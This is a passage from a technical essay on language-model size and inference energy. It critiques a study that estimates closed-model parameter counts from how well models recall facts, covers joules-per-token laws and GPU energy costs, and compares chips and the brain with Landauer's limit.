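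Sturb and LawrenceC also reran the whole first version of the study, from April 2026, which had estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. They found that the code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that 131 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems cut the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days without any review, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version stops penalizing wrong answers, excludes 89 questions, and estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% band from 1.5 to 15 trillion.

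That band reflects an error of about a factor of three in either direction, but some estimates for models of known size are further off. Li's method puts Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

The result about time held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC refitted it with controls for vendor and model family, without the open models that define the tiers, and with both ways of scoring. The gain stayed near zero each time.

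Li's size estimates depend on a correlation and on the assumption that the 1,400 questions are a fair sample of everything a model has stored. They do not come from the counting bound, because the answers, at 10 bits each, total only 14,000 bits, which would fit in about 7,000 parameters.

### Can skill shrink while facts stay?

Li reconciles the two trends by dividing a model's parameters into a share for facts, a share for procedures such as reasoning, and a share for language. Better training shrinks the last two, and the share for facts stays put. The argument needs four premises:

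1. A model cannot derive facts such as founding dates, so it must spend bits on each one.
2. Training already packs facts about as tightly as it can.
3. Better training can fit the same skills into fewer parameters.
4. Facts and skills do not share the same parameters to any great extent.

The counting argument shows that a model needs bits to store facts it can't derive, but real facts are less random than the ones in the theorem. Li notes that a founding year needs about 9 bits, since almost all plausible answers fall within a span of about 500 years. This reduces the bits needed per fact by a constant factor, so the bound still holds up to that factor.

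The evidence that training already packs facts tightly is much weaker. Allen-Zhu and Li changed useful capacity by a factor of ten just by labeling good text, so developers have had room to improve. Li's own data suggest that models miss many facts because the training text rarely states them. For places and institutions with articles in 16 or more languages, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. One reader of Sturb and LawrenceC's post suggested that developers may have little commercial reason to teach models the founding years of small towns. If so, the flat trend reflects what developers chose to train on, and the smallest model that could hold the same facts could be well below current sizes.

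Li's scores also depend on more than how much a model stores. Letting DeepSeek V4 Pro reason before answering raised its accuracy by 17.3 points with no change to its weights. On Li's scale, that equals a 12-fold increase in size, although reasoning raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models. Refusals lower the scores. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. If newer open models also refuse more often, their scores would understate their stored knowledge and hide part of a real gain over time.

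For skills, the best evidence is the change in published test scores at a fixed model size, which Li estimated from figures reported by the models' developers:

| Test | Models | Change per month at fixed size (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | +0.03 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 30 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 25 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 30 | +1.99 |

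The ordering fits the premise that skills compress. But GPQA Diamond also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, and models have improved on it fastest. Small models may therefore be able to retain facts that appear often in the training text, but not those that rarely appear. Training on similar questions could also account for some of the gain.

Nobody has measured how an ordinary model's capacity is divided between facts and general skills. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model without feed-forward blocks, where many researchers think facts are stored, could still store about 2 bits per parameter with enough training. Morris and colleagues found that a model trained on real text memorizes individual passages until its capacity is full. With more text than that, it memorizes less and begins to learn general patterns. This looks more like competition for the same parameters than a fixed division.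 Developers can at least train a partial separation, since a model with Engram's lookup tables depended on them for most of its trivia recall but little of its reading comprehension.

I would draw a weaker conclusion than Li does. Under the training practices of 2023 to 2026, smaller models have recalled fewer obscure facts, but the data do not show that this is unavoidable.

### A minimum size for reasoning

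In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that can combine facts without writing out its steps. They trained small models from scratch on networks of linked facts, such as "A is B's father" and "B is C's father". They then tested the models on facts that were missing from the training data but followed from it, such as who C's grandfather is, with ten options to choose from.

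With enough training, the best achievable score depended on the data, and the smallest model that could reach it had a finite size. Larger models could match that score but overfitted if trained too long. Wang and colleagues proved that this smallest size grows in proportion to graph search entropy, their measure of the uncertainty a model faces as it follows links through the network. In their experiments, a model of that size handled at most about 0.008 bits of this entropy per parameter, so each bit required at least about 125 parameters.

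That is 250 to 450 times less than the measured capacity for facts, though the two kinds of bit differ, so the ratio is only suggestive. Still, it is evidence against the idea that skill takes almost no parameters. The experiments used small models on mostly synthetic data, and the models could not write intermediate steps. A model that can write them may need fewer parameters but generate more tokens.

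No comparable result exists for reasoning in general. The natural definition of the minimum size is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No algorithm can compute it. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. But that program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so the complexity of the string it prints would be below a billion bits, which is a contradiction.

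There is therefore no general method for proving that a working model could not be smaller.

Defining the capability is also hard. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions with four options each, so a program could get a perfect score by storing the 396-bit answer key. A useful lower bound on model size has to refer to new problems of the same kind.

Knowing the minimum size of a model would not give the minimum cost of generating a token, because a small program can need a lot of computation. A program with the rules of chess and an exhaustive search fits in a few kilobytes and would play perfectly, but it would take longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move.

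### Moving facts out of the model

The counting bound applies only to questions a model must answer from its weights. If the model can search a database, the facts can be stored on disk instead. A billion 10-bit facts take up 1.25 GB, or perhaps 100 GB as ordinary sentences. The server reads the weights at every step but reads the disk only when a question requires it.

Each search adds tokens for the model to process. Suppose a request to Kimi K2.6 has the usual 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and one search adds 2,000 tokens of results before the answer. By the roofline figures, the rack takes about 0.34 milliseconds to process the results and another 0.1 to attend to them while writing the answer. This raises the arithmetic time for the request from 1.5 milliseconds to about 1.9, an increase of nearly 30%. If only one request in ten needs a search, the average increase is about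 3%.

The provider's gain depends on which parameters it can remove. Suppose moving facts out halves K2.6's total parameters but leaves the 32 billion active ones alone. With 200 users, when reading weights takes most of the time, the rack's output would rise about 1.7-fold even if every request included a search. Past 870 users, arithmetic limits the rack's output, so the smaller model would gain nothing and the searches would only add time. A full rack benefits only if the active parameters shrink as well. Halving those would save about 0.4 milliseconds per request, roughly the time one search adds.

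The 2,000 tokens come from how current search tools work. Picking out one fact among a billion takes 30 bits, which fit in two tokens from K2.6's vocabulary, and a 10-bit answer fits in one. Better retrieval could therefore cut the overhead greatly without changing the chips.

A model that relies on search still needs some stored knowledge to detect that a fact is missing and choose what to search for. Questions that chain facts together take more computation. To find the birthplace of a film's director, a model with neither fact in its weights must search for the director, read the result, and then search again. Each round adds tokens that every later step must reread, whereas a model with both facts in its weights may be able to answer at once.

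## Where the energy of a token goes today

Energy adds up differently from time. A chip can fetch numbers and combine them at the same moment, so the slower activity sets the time, but it pays in energy for both. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, found that runs on NVIDIA's A100 whose durations matched within 10% differed by up to 6.6 times in energy per GPU. Their model, which predicted the energy of A100 runs to within 3% to 7% on average, is

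energy = sum of (count of each operation × energy per operation) + static power × time.

A chip draws static power whenever it is switched on, even when idle. Choi, Bedard and colleagues combined the same kinds of energy use in *A Roofline Model of Energy* (2013), and Mark Horowitz's *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014) is a well-known early comparison of the energy used by arithmetic and memory access.

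### What each operation costs

The table gives energies in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). The A100 column comes from Karfakis and colleagues, and the H100 column comes from *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026). Both rely mainly on the same published benchmarks.

| Activity | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation in the matrix units | 0.70 pJ | 0.52 pJ |
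| One 16-bit operation in the general-purpose vector units | 13 pJ | |
| Moving a bit from the memory inside a core | 1.6 pJ | |
| Moving a bit from the cache that all cores share | 4.7 pJ | |
| Moving a bit from HBM | 13.1 pJ | 11.7 pJ |
| Moving a bit to another GPU | 8 pJ | |

Even the cheapest of these is more than a hundred million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit.

On an H100, reading a 16-bit weight from HBM takes about 187 pJ, and the arithmetic that uses it for one token takes about 1 pJ. A dense model therefore needs a batch size of about 180 before arithmetic uses as much energy as reading the weights. On an A100, reading a bit from HBM takes 13.1 pJ, of which 4.6 pJ is used in the memory itself and 8.5 pJ in moving the bit across the processor.

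Small batches also waste arithmetic, because the matrix units work on blocks of fixed width and the chip fills any unused width with zeros. For Llama 3.1 8B on an A100, Karfakis and colleagues found that this padding raised the number of operations up to 64-fold. The extra operations used up to a fifth of the energy above static power, even though they caused no delay, since memory limited the speed.

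### Adding up one Kimi K2.6 token

Suppose 10,000 users share the GB200 rack, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The 16-bit figure of 0.52 pJ per operation cannot be right for this machine, because 720 PFLOP/s would then take 374 kilowatts, and a full rack draws roughly 120. The table below assumes that the energy of an operation is proportional to its bits, which gives 0.13 pJ at 4 bits and 0.26 pJ at 8 bits. For HBM, it uses the H100's energy figure. The amount of attention arithmetic is derived from Epoch AI's estimates of rack time.

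| Activity | Amount per output token | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight arithmetic for the output token | 64 billion operations | 0.008 J |
| Weight arithmetic for eight input tokens | 512 billion operations | 0.067 J |
| Attention arithmetic | about 250 billion operations | 0.065 J |
| Reading the shared weights | 50 MB | 0.005 J |
| Reading the user's KV cache | 278 MB | 0.026 J |
| Sending vectors to experts on other GPUs and back | about 93 MB | 0.006 J |
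| Total | | about 0.18 J |

Epoch AI's corrected estimate is that a rack draws 120 kilowatts and produces 400,000 tokens per second, which works out to 0.30 J per output token. The 0.12 J not yet accounted for has to cover static power, repeated reads from on-chip memory, the CPUs, the network switches and the fans. This split is rough because it depends on a guess at the energy used by 4-bit arithmetic. Whether the total is 0.18 J or 0.30 J, the 64 billion operations needed for the output token itself use less than 5% of it.

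Batch size changes only the row for reading the weights. That read takes about 47 J per step, so each token's share is 0.05 J with 870 users. With 100 users it is 0.47 J, more than all the other rows together. The cache row grows with the length of the conversation. With about 128,000 tokens already in the cache, generating each output token requires reading 4.2 GB, which takes 0.39 J.

Cooling and power conversion use additional energy. Data center operators report this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power entering the building divided by the power reaching the computers. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers should judge inference by the energy it uses per token, gives an industry average PUE of about 1.56 and a range of 1.08 to 1.09 for the best sites. With this overhead, the 0.30 J becomes about 0.47 J at an average site and 0.32 J at one of the best.

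### Measured joules per token

Published measurements cover mostly small models, and they vary enormously with the way the model runs.

| Model and setup | Chip | Energy per output token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, one user | H200 | 2.2 J |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 16 users | H200 | 0.19 J |
| Llama 3.2 1B, batches of up to 1,024 | H100 | 0.018 J |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 12 users, decode only | GH200 | 0.32 to 0.64 J |
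| 65-billion-parameter class, 16 bits, batch of 8 | H100 | about 3.5 J |
| 65-billion-parameter class, 4 bits, batch of 8 | H100 | about 1.2 J |

The first two rows come from *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026), and the third from *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026). The same small model took about 120 times as much energy per token in the first setup as in the third. The chips differ little, so most of the gap comes from batching and software. Vellaisamy and colleagues used a general research library, while Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues used NVIDIA's serving software. *Position* compiled the last two rows from separate studies, so the threefold gain from 4-bit weights is approximate.

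Idle power explains part of the waste in small batches. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured the power that an H100 draws with a model loaded and nothing running. This idle power accounted for 61% of the energy of a small request to Llama 3.2 1B, and 28% with long prompts and a larger batch.

Companies have mostly disclosed energy per prompt. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, or about 860 J. AI chips used 58% of that, CPUs and their memory 25%, idle reserve machines 10%, and cooling and other overhead 8%. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, without explaining what the figure included. Neither company published the number of tokens behind its figure, so the figures can't be converted to joules per token.

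### The Token-Energy Law

Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, propose a short formula for decode, published in October 2026:

energy per output token = c + α × (weight bytes ÷ batch size) + β × (cache bytes) + P × (time per output token).

The first three terms describe work. Niu and colleagues refer to the two byte counts together as active bytes. The last term covers energy that accumulates with time, so a slow run uses more energy than a fast one that moves the same bytes.

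Each combination of model and platform has its own four fitted coefficients. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B, all dense and run at 16-bit precision, and the platforms were NVIDIA's GH200 and GB300. On workloads not used for fitting, the predicted averages were within 3.73% of the measurements. On the GB300, dropping the time term raised the worst error to between 28% and 35%, and dropping the bytes term raised it to between 11% and 29%.

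For Qwen2.5-7B on the GH200, c is 0.012 J, α is 0.119 J per gigabyte of weights, β is 0.180 J per gigabyte of cache and P is 140 watts. With 12 users and an average context of 6,144 tokens, Niu and colleagues measured 0.323 J per token. Each step reads about 14 GB of weights, or 1.2 GB per user, which takes 0.14 J. Reading the user's cache takes another 0.06 J. Subtracting these and c leaves about 0.11 J for the time term.

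Doubling the batch size would halve the weight term and not change the cache term. Doubling the context length would double the cache term. In the measurements, the largest batch used 33% to 47% less energy per token than the smallest at the same context length.

The coefficients also make physical sense. The weight coefficient is 119 pJ per byte, a little above the 93 to 105 pJ that benchmarks give for HBM. The constant is close to the 0.008 J that the model's 15 billion operations should take. Niu and colleagues caution against reading the terms as separately metered components, but the agreement suggests the two ways of accounting describe the same energy use.

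The law takes decode time as an input, so predicting the energy of a new deployment requires a separate prediction of its speed. It also assumes that every token in a batch uses the same weights, which is false for a mixture of experts.

### The SIMPLE law

Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues wanted a formula that works for a model nobody has measured. Theirs, from November 2026, covers prefill as well as decode and uses one set of four coefficients for all models:

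energy per output token = θ₁ × d²L × (input ÷ output) + θ₂ × dLR × (input + output ÷ 2) + θ₃ × dL + θ₀.

Here d is the length of a token's vector, L is the number of layers, and R is the ratio of key-value heads to query heads. The first term is the energy used to process the prompt, divided by the number of tokens in the answer. The second is the energy used to reread the cache, and the last two are a constant energy per token.

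They fitted it to 13 dense models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on an H100, with inputs and outputs of 64 to 4,096 tokens. The average error was 12%, and 13% for models left out of the fitting. Vartziotis and colleagues' formula was off by 38% on the same data, partly because it uses six operations per parameter, a figure meant for training.

For Llama 3.1 8B with 512 input tokens and 512 output tokens, the terms are 0.018 J for the prompt, 0.026 J for the cache and 0.025 J for the rest, for a total of 0.069 J. Doubling the input raises the total by about half.

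Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues also applied the law to coding agents. The median request in a study of GitHub Copilot had 68,000 tokens of context, 63,000 of them already cached, and 247 tokens of output. For Llama 3.1 8B, the law gives 669 J for such a request, compared with 138 J for one with 5,000 tokens of context and the same output. Rereading the cache accounts for 86% of the 669 J.

These figures are a long extrapolation, since 68,000 tokens is 17 times the longest input in the data. The law also has no term for attention arithmetic that grows with the square of the prompt length, so it probably understates the energy of long uncached prompts.

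It also leaves out the batch size. All its data came from heavily loaded GPUs, so it cannot predict what happens when there are few users. Vellaisamy and colleagues provide the evidence on sparsity. With one user, a mixture of experts with about 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion used 22.5 J per token, compared with 2.4 J for the dense Llama 3.2 1B. With 16 users and longer prompts, the mixture of experts used 3.4 J and the dense model 2.2 J. Their software ran every expert as a separate multiplication, so the extra energy should be smaller in a real service.

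### Cheaper tokens, more expensive requests

Vellaisamy and colleagues' study, from August 2026, shows why a falling figure for joules per token need not mean that anyone saved energy. They split the energy of a batch into a fixed part, mostly prefill, and a part that grows with the number of output tokens N:

energy = fixed + N × energy per step.

For Llama 3.2 1B on an H200, with 16 users and about 4,000 tokens of context, a batch took 1,190 J when each user received 10 tokens and 5,930 J when each received 512. Those figures imply a fixed energy use of about 1,100 J per batch, plus 9.4 J per generation step. Spreading the fixed energy over 8,192 tokens instead of 160 lowered the energy per token from 7.46 J to 0.72 J, although each request used five times as much energy.

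Energy per token also rises when answers get very long, because every new token enlarges the cache. For Llama 3.1 8B with 16 users, it rose from 0.55 J at 128 output tokens to 2.36 J at 8,192. Under the SIMPLE law, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model given a short mathematics problem uses the least energy per token when its output is only about 330 tokens long.

Reasoning models go far past that point. Raising this model's output from 2,048 to 8,145 tokens multiplies its predicted energy per problem by 10.4. Over the same range, its score on a competition exam rose from 2% to 44%, and accuracy per joule was highest at about 3,500 tokens. Joules per token is a poor guide to these changes, so a provider comparing systems needs joules per finished task.

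### When power is the limit

*Position* writes the output of a data center as

tokens per second = the lesser of (arithmetic rate ÷ operations per token) and (power delivered to the computers ÷ joules per token), times utilization.

Suppose a site has a 15-megawatt connection and 100 GB200 racks that could produce 40 million tokens per second. With a PUE of 1.56, the computers receive 9.6 megawatts, which at 0.30 J per token is enough for only 32 million tokens per second, so power is the limit. Cutting the energy per token by a fifth would raise output to the full 40 million. With a PUE of 1.08, the computers receive 13.9 megawatts and the chips are the limit.

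*Position* also offers a less convincing test for a single H100. It compares the energy per operation that the chip would use at peak speed, about 0.7 pJ, with the 9 pJ that a workload uses, and classes the chip as short of power. The 9 pJ comes from dividing the energy used by a 65-billion-parameter model by the operation count of a model three times as large. Correcting this gives 27 pJ and widens the gap, but the gap is mostly due to the chip waiting for memory while running a small batch, so more electricity would not make it faster. *Position* concedes that the answer changes if one uses the speed the chip actually reaches. At that speed, the two energies are equal by definition when the chip gets the power it draws, so power is the limit only if a site cannot supply what its installed chips would use.

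For chips already in place, that condition depends partly on software. Vellaisamy and colleagues recorded an average of about 560 watts from an H200 while it was mostly processing prompts. Over requests with 128 tokens of output, the chip was busy only 57% of the time and averaged about 270 watts. Software that fills the idle time lowers the energy per token but raises the power the chip draws. A data center planned around the lower wattage could then run short of electricity before it ran out of chip time.

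## Landauer's limit and the energy floor of computation

A chip turns almost all the electricity it draws into heat. Most of that heat comes from how engineers build chips, but thermodynamics requires some of it whenever a computer discards information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated the minimum in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961).

### The heat from erasing a bit

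Landauer pictured a bit as a particle in one of two wells separated by a barrier. The left well represents 0 and the right well represents 1. The task is to reset the bit to 1, wherever the particle starts.

A machine that adjusted its push to the particle's position could move it over the barrier and recover the energy on the way down. But a computer resets a bit with the same push whatever its value, so a particle starting in either well ends at rest in the right-hand one. Without friction, the laws of mechanics also work in reverse, and the reversed push would have to send that particle to two different places. Those laws allow only one outcome, so the reset needs friction, which produces heat.

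Entropy, a measure of how many arrangements a system could be in, gives the amount:

1. Before the reset, the bit has two equally likely states and an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Afterwards it has one state and an entropy of zero.
2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2.
3. Heat Q entering surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q ÷ T, so Q is at least kT ln 2.

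At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, Landauer's limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

An operation erases information if its input cannot be recovered from its output. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so if the inputs are random and the gate overwrites them, it loses about 1.2 bits on average. A NOT gate loses nothing, because its input is always the opposite of its output. Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, adds that a program also loses information when two of its branches merge. Copying a bit onto blank memory loses none. Landauer's principle therefore sets a minimum energy for discarding information, but not for arithmetic itself.

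A machine with an endless supply of blank memory would never have to erase anything, but preparing blank memory also takes energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) therefore applies Landauer's limit only to machines that reuse their memory, as every server does.

### How many bits a token erases

Kimi K2.6 on the GB200 rack uses about 0.30 J of energy and about 830 billion operations per output token, including the token's share of prompt processing and attention. The Landauer minimum depends on how many bits each operation erases.

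The simplest count of erased bits comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). An operation takes in two n-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses at least n bits. A 4-bit multiply-add is two operations, so it loses at least 8 bits. Real multiplier circuits also discard intermediate results. Carlsmith cites a study in which the most efficient standard design erases 8n² bits, or 128 for a 4-bit multiplication.

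Ordinary chips erase roughly one bit every time a transistor switches. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that even a highly optimized chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation.

The table treats every operation as 4-bit.

| What counts as erased | Bits per output token | Landauer minimum | 0.30 J as a multiple of the minimum |
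|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finished token | 17 | 5 × 10^-20 J | 6 × 10^18 |
| 4 bits per operation | 3.3 × 10^12 | 9.5 × 10^-9 J | 32 million |
| 128 bits per multiplication | 5.3 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^-7 J | 2 million |
| 3,000 switches per operation | 2.5 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^-6 J | 42,000 |

The same token on the same rack is anywhere from 42,000 to 6 billion billion times above the limit, depending on the count.

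Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, calculate that generating a token takes about 5 × 10^19 times the Landauer minimum. They divide 1.8 J, which they take as a typical measured energy per token, by 3.4 × 10^-20 J, the minimum for erasing 12 bits. The division is correct, but 12 bits is roughly the information in the finished token and leaves out the computation needed to choose it.

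They estimate that this work takes about 10^12 operations. If each operation erased 10 bits, the minimum would be 2.9 × 10^-8 J and the ratio would drop to about 60 million. About 12 of the 20 orders of magnitude in their gap therefore come from the number of operations the model performs.

### Why transistors stop far above the limit

*The World Model Planning Accelerator* (*WMPA*, 2026), a paper on chips for robots, calls Landauer's limit the ultimate floor but bases its estimates on a more practical one, the number of gates a computation needs multiplied by the energy to switch a gate. Nearly all current chips use CMOS circuits, and three effects keep their switching energy high.

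A bit held by an energy barrier of only kT ln 2 is useless, because thermal noise would flip it half the time. For a barrier of height E, the chance of a flip is about e^(−E/kT). An H100 has 80 billion transistors running at 1.83 billion cycles per second, so there are about 10^25 chances for a flip each day. Keeping errors to about one a day requires a barrier of about 58 kT, or 2.4 × 10^-19 J, around 80 times the Landauer limit. Ordinary circuits turn that energy into heat at every switch, although thermodynamics does not require it. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J per switch.

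**Wires.** Each signal must also charge a wire, which takes energy C × V², where C is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. On-chip wires have had a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimeter since at least 2007. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an H100 charges about 240 nanometers of wire for each transistor that switches. At 0.7 volts, that takes 2.4 × 10^-17 J, about 8,000 times the Landauer limit.

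Lowering the voltage saves energy, but a transistor that is switched off still leaks some current. At room temperature, this current falls at best tenfold for every 60-millivolt drop in gate voltage. At 36 millivolts, the lowest voltage at which theory allows a transistor to switch, the on and off currents would differ by a factor of only about four. Low-voltage circuits are also slower, so they leak for longer during each operation. One study of a multiplier found the least total energy at around 0.2 volts.

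Leakage is a smaller problem at today's voltages. An H100 would waste 520 watts if its transistors leaked as much as older, flat ones, but about 0.01 watts with the leakage of modern fin-shaped ones.

### The room left in conventional chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu add the energy used in switching and in wires, and their central estimate is that CMOS can reach at most 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. That is 2.1 × 10^-16 J per operation, about 74,000 times the minimum heat from erasing one bit. They give a 50% chance that improvement will stop before chips become about 207 times as efficient as the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

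The figure of 207 comes from converting the limit to 16 bits, assuming that energy scales with the square of the number of bits. Real chips gain less from low precision than this assumes. The GB200 rack manages about 6 × 10^12 4-bit operations per joule, which is 780 times below the limit. But the most optimistic end of the range is too generous, because it includes wires that use 2.5 × 10^-21 J per signal, which is less than kT ln 2 and far too little to carry a bit reliably.

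The limit also leaves out memory. At 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, the arithmetic for one Kimi K2.6 token would take 0.0002 J. But reading the weights and cache from today's HBM and sending vectors between GPUs takes about 0.037 J. Even if everything else used no energy, the token's total would fall only about eightfold from 0.30 J. Larger savings need memory and links that use less energy per bit.

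*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group Forethought labels a rough note, estimates that chips could become about 2 orders of magnitude more efficient within the current paradigm and about 6 in total as they approach Landauer's limit. The first estimate is the same 200-fold figure, so it adds no independent evidence. For the second, Forethought assumes that an 8-bit operation erases 10 bits, which allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today.

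The 8n² formula gives 512 erasures for an 8-bit multiplication, which reduces the room for improvement from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 4.8. If each erasure also released the 2.4 × 10^-19 J that reliability requires in an ordinary circuit, only about 3 orders of magnitude would remain, which is close to the estimate for CMOS. A gain of six orders of magnitude would therefore require circuits that erase almost nothing beyond the unavoidable bits and recover nearly all the energy they store. All of these gains require new chips, so none is available on a fixed chip stock.

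### Computing without erasing

A computer could get below Landauer's limit by never discarding information. In 1961, Landauer described a gate that performs AND on two bits, stores the result in a third and keeps both inputs, so no information is lost. But he thought a machine built from such gates would be useless because it would fill up with intermediate results, and clearing them would release the heat it had saved. In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding* (1994), Landauer looked back on the field's early conjectures, including his own, and wrote that most had turned out to be wrong.

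Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found the way around the problem:

1. Run the program forwards and keep every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer onto blank memory.
3. Run the program backwards, which returns all the intermediate results to blank.

Only the input and the answer remain. The procedure takes about twice as many steps and needs memory for the intermediate results, though other versions use less memory and take more time.

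The method suits language models reasonably well. A matrix multiplication keeps adding products to a running sum, and in exact integer arithmetic the computer can undo each addition by subtracting the same product. It can also uncompute the KV cache, because the cache can be recomputed from the text. When the conversation ends, the computer only has to erase the text, at no more than about 17 bits per token. So the tiny minimum in *Photons = Tokens* is about right for a fully reversible computer, which nobody has built at this scale.

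Avoiding erasure saves energy only if the hardware also switches gradually. A circuit that suddenly charges a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V loses ½CV² as heat. If it raises the voltage gradually over a time t, through a resistance R, it loses about (RC ÷ t) × CV², so taking twice as long halves the loss. Bennett describes other reversible machines whose heat per step also approaches zero only as their speed does. Real circuits leak current the whole time, however, so below some speed, slowing down further would increase the total energy used.

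A chip that runs ten times slower needs ten times the circuit area to produce the same output in the same time. At the 2023 prices that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu use, an H100 costs $30,000 and its electricity over five years about $3,000. Suppose a reversible chip cost the same, ran at a tenth of the speed and used a tenth of the energy per operation. Matching one H100 would take ten of these chips, so a buyer would spend an extra $270,000 on chips to save $2,700 on electricity. Reversible chips would have to be far cheaper, or electricity far scarcer, to be worth buying. Michael Frank, who has worked on reversible computing for decades, told Carlsmith that the tradeoff between heat and speed is the field's biggest challenge.

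### The brain as a test case

The human brain has a very different design and runs on about 20 watts. Carlsmith surveyed estimates of how much computing power would match its abilities and found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. Dividing 20 watts by these rates gives the energy per operation, which the table compares with the Landauer limit at body temperature and with the GB200 rack's 0.17 pJ.

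| Operations per second | Energy per operation | Multiple of the Landauer limit | Compared with the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 pJ | 670 million | 12 times more |
| 10^15 | 0.02 pJ | 6.7 million | 8 times less |
| 10^17 | 0.0002 pJ | 67,000 | 800 times less |

These figures count all of the brain's energy as computation. Carlsmith cites loose estimates that 40% goes to tasks other than signaling, such as maintaining cells. Hard thinking uses only about 5% more energy than rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), so the brain draws most of its power even at rest, much like a chip's static power.

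Carlsmith also used Landauer's principle to look for an upper bound on the computation needed to match the brain. At body temperature, 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can replace it, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough. The first assumption could fail in principle, since a brain might compute reversibly, but the evidence suggests that it doesn't. A single spike, the pulse by which a neuron signals, releases 10^10 to 10^11 kT. Some cell machinery does come close to the limit, and Carlsmith cites a study that puts protein assembly only about ten times above it.

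Others have argued about whether the brain as a whole is near the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has claimed that it falls short by about six orders of magnitude, which would leave machines a great deal of room to surpass it. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that it is within about one order of magnitude of what its size and kind of circuit allow. Cannell's case has three parts:

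- A reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 J), over 50 times the Landauer limit.
- Sending a bit along a wire costs about that much for every nanometer, or 0.1 pJ per millimeter. The brain's wiring would then need up to about 1 watt.
- A synapse, the junction between two neurons, performs something like an 8-bit analog multiplication, which needs around 100,000 charge carriers. All the synapses together would need another 0.1 to 1 watt.

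*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply, disputes each part. A machine can recover most of the energy that represents a bit, however reliable the bit is. Moving a bit has no minimum cost, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data for free. A digital 8-bit multiplication could in theory take as little as 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog one. (With 512 erasures it would take about 9, still hundreds of times less.)

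A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* checked Cannell's figure for reliable signaling over wires against an ordinary network cable. Ten-gigabit Ethernet sends data 100 meters using 2 to 5 watts at each end, or 0.002 to 0.005 pJ per bit per millimeter. That is at least 20 times below Cannell's figure, which therefore cannot be a general minimum for wires.

Cannell replied that he meant the limits of conventional, irreversible computers and agreed that he should say so. Much of the disagreement then disappears, because he assumes a particular type of circuit and his critics assume only the laws of physics. The remaining question is how much computation the brain's work requires. Cannell treats each synaptic event as a useful operation at fairly high precision. If much of that activity is redundant, a better design could do the same work with less energy.

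At the CMOS estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, a 20-watt chip could perform about 10^17 4-bit operations per second, the top of Carlsmith's range. If matching the brain takes that many, the brain is about as efficient as conventional chips are ever likely to be, at least in arithmetic. If 10^15 is enough, the same chip could do the arithmetic on 0.2 watts, although moving the data would take more.

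## Unconventional hardware and the floors it could move

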